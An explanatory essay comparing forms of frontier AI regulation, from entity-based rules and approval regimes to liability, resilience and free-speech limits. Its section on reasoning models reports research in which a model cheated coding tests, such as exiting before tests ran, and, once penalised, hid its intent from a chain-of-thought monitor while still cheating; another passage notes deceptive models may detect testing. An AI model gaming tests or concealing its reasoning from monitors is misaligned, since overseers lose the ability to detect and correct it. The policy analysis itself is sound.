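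Regulating use is attractive because a law against fraud, for example, leaves honest users of the same model alone. But *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that if a model learns to deceive people, it does so in training. Its users can rarely detect or correct the problem, and may even be the victims.

Rules on use can also impose a heavy burden. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affected decisions about jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a company advertising a job on social media might have needed one, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

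### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the few companies at the frontier of AI development, which they estimate include five to ten American firms. In their sample wording, the law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Small start-ups would have no duties. Officials can also track a company's spending more easily than changes in how it trains models.

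Their best argument is that some dangers don't come from any one model. Suppose a company has a very capable model that contains no information about making biological weapons, and a much weaker one that does. Each might pass a safety test, but someone who used them together could be dangerous. A rule about the properties of models also wouldn't cover a company that let a spy steal a training method, or one that quietly abolished the committee that was supposed to stop a risky release.

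Regulating the company also avoids having to define a "new" model. Developers constantly adjust their models, so a duty to report on each new one leads to arguments about which changes make a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that companies instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities they have found, and report major decisions in between. They also warn against rules that apply only once a developer finds a dangerous ability, because such rules give developers a reason not to look for one.

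A company could try to stay under the limit by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and with so few large developers this would be easy to spot. A harder problem is that less advanced models may become dangerous too. A competitor that distils a leading model might spend far less than $1 billion, and once a developer publishes its weights, regulating the developer does little to control the copies. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no good answer. They consider restricting who may possess powerful models, but worry that this would limit personal liberty.

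### Approval before release

A stricter law would require a developer to get permission before releasing a model. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine the comparison with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires tests of a new drug and uses the results to decide whether a company may sell it. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. Companies test more than they otherwise would because the regulator's standard is higher than their own. They also have a reason to behave well, since their future profits depend on getting more drugs approved.

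The system works for drugs partly because officials know what they are approving and what might go wrong. Reviewers check for liver damage, for example, and have good data on how often it occurs and what it leads to. Nobody has a comparable list of harms for AI. Testers can try the bad scenarios they imagine, but they may miss important ones. Carpenter and Ezell note that financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

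Refusing approval also achieves less for a model than for a drug. A rejected drug usually goes unused, but a developer can still use a rejected model internally, and someone can steal it. Even the FDA has trouble getting companies to study a drug further once it is on sale. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do so.

*Certified Safe* proposes a system based mainly on aircraft certification, and tries to solve some of these problems by starting oversight earlier. A developer would need permission before a large training run. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of safety requirements and an experiment to test each one. The developer could release the model only after meeting every requirement, and under conditions the regulator set.

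The proposal recognises that writing a complete list and finding reliable experiments would be major challenges. It also cites the record of American commercial aviation, which had only two deaths between 2010 and the report's publication in 2024. That figure excludes the 346 people who died in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The Federal Aviation Administration had relied heavily on Boeing staff to certify the aircraft. If AI officials depended on developers for expertise in the same way, people could trust an approval more than they should.

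Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of an approval system for AI. American drug law began in 1906 without a general power to block new drugs. Congress added safety review in 1938 and required proof of effectiveness in 1962, as testing methods improved. AI law could develop the same way, starting with reports and registration. But disasters prompted much of the progress in drug law, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI disasters might be hard to recover from.

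### Making developers plan

If officials can't list the requirements themselves, they can make developers look for the risks. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed rules to be the main form of regulation. They compare management-based regulation to a dog's leash, which allows some freedom as long as a person holds the other end. Under this approach, a developer would identify what could go wrong, test for it, fix problems, monitor the system after release, and keep records that auditors could examine.

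They would still allow a few specific requirements where the right response is clear. For example, a chatbot might have to give a crisis line number to someone who asks how to harm themselves. Developers with bad records could face stricter planning rules, including having to get the regulator's approval for their plans.

One of their examples also shows the weakness of this approach, which is that a plan can require supervision without ensuring that anyone pays attention. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but could not work out what she was. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. But the company already had a safety driver in the car, who was allegedly watching television on a phone.

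Coglianese and Crum accept that firms may treat planning as a formality, so they want audits. They cite Bennear's study of pollution planning laws and a fall in foodborne illness after food-safety planning rules. AI has no comparable measure of harm, so a regulator might not know whether developers' plans had made their models safer.

### Making someone pay

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm without an official having to judge their plans. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) argues for it as an alternative to many of the advance duties in the draft EU AI Act. The draft required training data to be complete and free of errors. The paper points out that nobody can check this without knowing the full truth about whatever the data describe, and that truth changes over time. The final Act requires it only "to the best extent possible".

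They want regulation to focus on inputs, but through liability rather than a list of acceptable data. A company that knows it must correct unlawful outputs has a reason to track its training data and know how to retrain the model.

Under the proposal, who pays would depend on what caused the problem and how often the system changes. For example, if a car park uses AI to read number plates, the developer should update the system when the country changes its plate design, but the car park is responsible if a driver gets in with a fake plate. If someone manipulates the data of a chatbot that keeps learning from its users, the developer and the company offering the chatbot would share liability.

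Liability works best when the victim can trace the harm to a company that can afford to pay for it. Superfund suits were a strong threat because the government could connect waste at a dump to the companies that had sent it there. It would be much harder to show that an attacker had learned a crucial step from one model rather than another. No company could compensate everyone harmed by a pandemic, and the threat of bankruptcy gives a company the same incentive whether an accident would cost ten times its value or a thousand times.

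Open-weight models are another difficulty. Kretschmer and colleagues would place liability mainly on whoever adapts the model for a particular purpose. That is reasonable when a bank adapts a model for its customers, but useless when whoever removed the safeguards is anonymous.

The EU has moved partly in this direction. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and is due to apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

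### Preparing for harm

All these rules will sometimes fail, so some researchers would put more effort into limiting the damage. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, a policy that depends on keeping such models from people who would misuse them will eventually fail. Better hospitals and more secure software would still help, no matter who built the model or where.

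They don't reject other defences. They expect AI to transform society, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how quickly this happens. Two of them had set out a related view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet and rejects treating it as a separate species.

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) disagrees that AI is a normal technology in this sense, partly because it may introduce autonomous agents that the law doesn't yet recognise. Hadfield uses electricity to make a different point, that governments regulate its supply as well as the appliances that use it. On this view, society can adapt to AI and still regulate the underlying models.

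Hadfield's own proposal starts with a confidential government registry of leading models, much like the one in *AI Model Registries*. Business customers would again have to check that a model was registered, so officials could quickly stop its legal commercial use by suspending the registration. The registry would also give the government the information it needed to write better rules later. The government still could not stop someone from running a downloaded copy in secret, and resilience matters most in those cases.

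How far resilience can replace controls on development depends on the danger. Vaccines take much longer to produce than software updates, so the case for stopping developers from building dangerous abilities into models is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity.

### Do these rules restrict speech?

American courts could strike down some of these rules under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, favour restricting dangerous AI and examine which restrictions would survive. They think the Amendment probably protects the algorithms that researchers write, but not model weights. It probably also protects text that people create with a model, though the model itself has no right to free speech.

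The distinction between algorithms and weights comes partly from a 1990s case in which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the government's requirement that he get an export licence to publish an encryption program. A federal district court ruled that the program's source code was speech, because people use code to communicate ideas. Mark and Scher read a later appeal decision as excluding object code, which gives instructions to a machine. Weights look more like object code, because they are billions of numbers that people don't read to learn the author's opinion. But the case left no binding precedent, and researchers publish weights so that others can study them.

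The law on outputs is unsettled too. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Other judges have blocked state laws on deceptive campaign material, in cases about the speech of people using AI.

A design-stage rule may still face a free-speech challenge. A limit on computing power doesn't depend on what a model says, so it should be relatively easy to defend. But a ban on training with virology papers singles out a subject, and courts are especially suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government could reply that anyone may still read and publish the papers, and that the ban applies only to making a tool. A narrow rule about weapons would be much more likely to survive a challenge than a broad rule about harmful ideas.

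Requiring approval before release also raises the problem of prior restraint, which means stopping speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow an approval system with proper procedures, even if the First Amendment covers models. In the film censorship case *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required quick decisions and prompt access to a court. An AI regulator could struggle to decide quickly if its tests took months. Secrecy orders for AI research would face a stricter standard, requiring the government to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

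### When a rule makes a model harder to check

A rule can also be lawful and well intended but require the wrong thing. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on using race as a variable in AI systems. A lender's model could still discriminate by race through postcodes, which often correlate with it. The ban could make discrimination worse if it stopped the lender from using data on race to check for it.

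Models' written reasoning provides a more detailed case, which Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI describe in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They were training a model to write programs that passed a set of tests, and it found ways to pass without doing the work, such as making the program exit before the tests ran. The model often wrote in its reasoning that it planned to cheat. A second model that monitored this reasoning caught 95 per cent of two common kinds of cheating, while a monitor that saw only the first model's actions caught 60 per cent.

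The researchers then penalised the model when the monitor found bad intentions in its reasoning. The model stopped writing most of them down but kept cheating, and the monitor could no longer detect it. The penalty had taught the model to hide its plans, and may not have taught it to give any of them up.

A legislator who read a model's plan to cheat might well want to ban such reasoning. Suppose a law limited how much of it a model could produce, and a model cheated on 100 of 1,000 tasks, of which the monitor caught 95. After more training to comply with the law, the model might cheat on 60 tasks, of which the monitor caught five. Detected cheating would have fallen from 95 cases to five, but undetected cheating would have risen from five to 55. These numbers are invented, but Baker and colleagues observed the same kind of change.

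Such a law would be a performance standard, so leaving the method to the developer would not prevent the mistake. The developer could meet the standard by making the measurement less reliable, just as a factory owner could by moving the chimney monitor.

#### A ban on training against the reasoning

The opposite rule would prohibit developers from rewarding or penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning. The experiment gives some reason to think this would preserve a useful warning sign. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), written by a large group that included researchers at several leading developers, is more cautious. It recommends that developers measure how well others can monitor their models' reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

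This caution is reasonable because a developer could change a model's reasoning without scoring it directly. Rewarding polished final answers might alter the reasoning too, since the same weights produce both. The developer might also train the model on examples of reasoning that staff had cleaned up. Lawmakers would have to specify which of these practices a ban covered, and auditors would need the training code and logs to enforce it.

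Even a perfect ban on penalising a model's reasoning would address only one cause of less visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that a model's ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. A better pretrained model may therefore reveal less of its thinking even if nobody penalises its reasoning. A legislature could hardly prohibit better pretraining to keep reasoning visible.

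A narrow ban still seems worthwhile for now, because developers can usually score a model's answers and actions instead of its reasoning. The ban should expire after a year or two unless the regulator renews it, since researchers may find a safe way to train on reasoning, or the reasoning may become too uninformative to protect. The regulator should also be able to waive the ban in the meantime, a power that EPA lacked at Yorktown.

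### What happened to Anthropic's promise

A planning duty avoids this kind of mistake by letting the developer choose the method, but then the developer also decides how strict to be. In a 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their abilities. In February 2026 it replaced that policy and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

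Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped would no longer be able to do useful safety research. It also thought that a single company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards without government help. Its new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular public reports on risk.

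The argument about competitors is serious, because a pause by one company gives the public little protection if a rival releases an equally dangerous model a few months later. But competitors already existed when Anthropic made the promise, and a commitment to stop matters most when stopping is expensive. Anthropic also benefits commercially from the change, so there is reason to treat its judgement of the risks with some caution.

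Critics raised the decision again in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the dropped commitments. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed, including safety researchers and people who want faster AI development, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead.

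Anthropic's original promise was voluntary, but companies might be able to drop their promises even under a legal duty to plan. California's SB 53 would let a company drop a promise to pause, although it would have to tell the public and give a reason.

The chemical planning laws could change firms' behavior more easily because many ways of using less solvent also saved money. An AI developer that pauses gives up revenue and possibly its lead. Planning requirements alone are unlikely to make developers accept those losses, just as Responsible Care, which had no penalties, did not make its members improve faster than other chemical firms.

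If competition keeps a careful company from pausing, the obvious remedy is a rule that also binds its competitors. A law could set minimum conditions for continuing to train a model and require a company to get the regulator's consent before weakening its plan. This would answer much of Anthropic's argument within one country. Foreign competitors would remain, so a long pause would probably need an international agreement.

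### When does each form of rule suit?

A prescriptive rule suits a practice that is clearly harmful or useful whichever developer uses it, if officials can check compliance and correct the rule quickly. Requiring developers to keep training logs meets these conditions fairly well, and a temporary ban on penalising visible reasoning may meet them too. A rule prescribing the best way to train a model would not meet them, because researchers don't agree on what the best way is and the answer may change within months.

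Performance standards are better when officials can measure the harm itself and developers can't easily improve the test result without reducing that harm. A limit on how much an open-weight model can help with biological weapons, even after fine-tuning, could work if the tests were good enough. A limit on deception would be much less reliable at present, because a deceptive model may detect that it is being tested.

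Planning duties make sense when developers know much more than officials and the risks vary from one model to another. The regulator needs auditors who can tell a serious plan from an empty one, and the law needs a minimum standard wherever safety would cost the developer a great deal. Spending is a sensible basis for deciding which companies must plan, as long as other rules cover smaller developers with dangerous models.

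Approval before release is easiest to justify when a mistake would cause severe and irreversible harm, and when there are only a few developers, whose models can be tested in advance for a known danger. Publishing the weights of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon is the clearest case. Requiring approval for every update to a closed model would delay many harmless changes, including safety fixes, even though the developer could withdraw a bad update.

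Liability is useful for harms that victims can trace and companies can afford to pay for, such as defamation by a chatbot. The law should concentrate on use when a harm depends mainly on what a person does with an ordinary ability, such as using a model's ability to write emails to commit fraud. Resilience is necessary whichever rules a government chooses, because it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.
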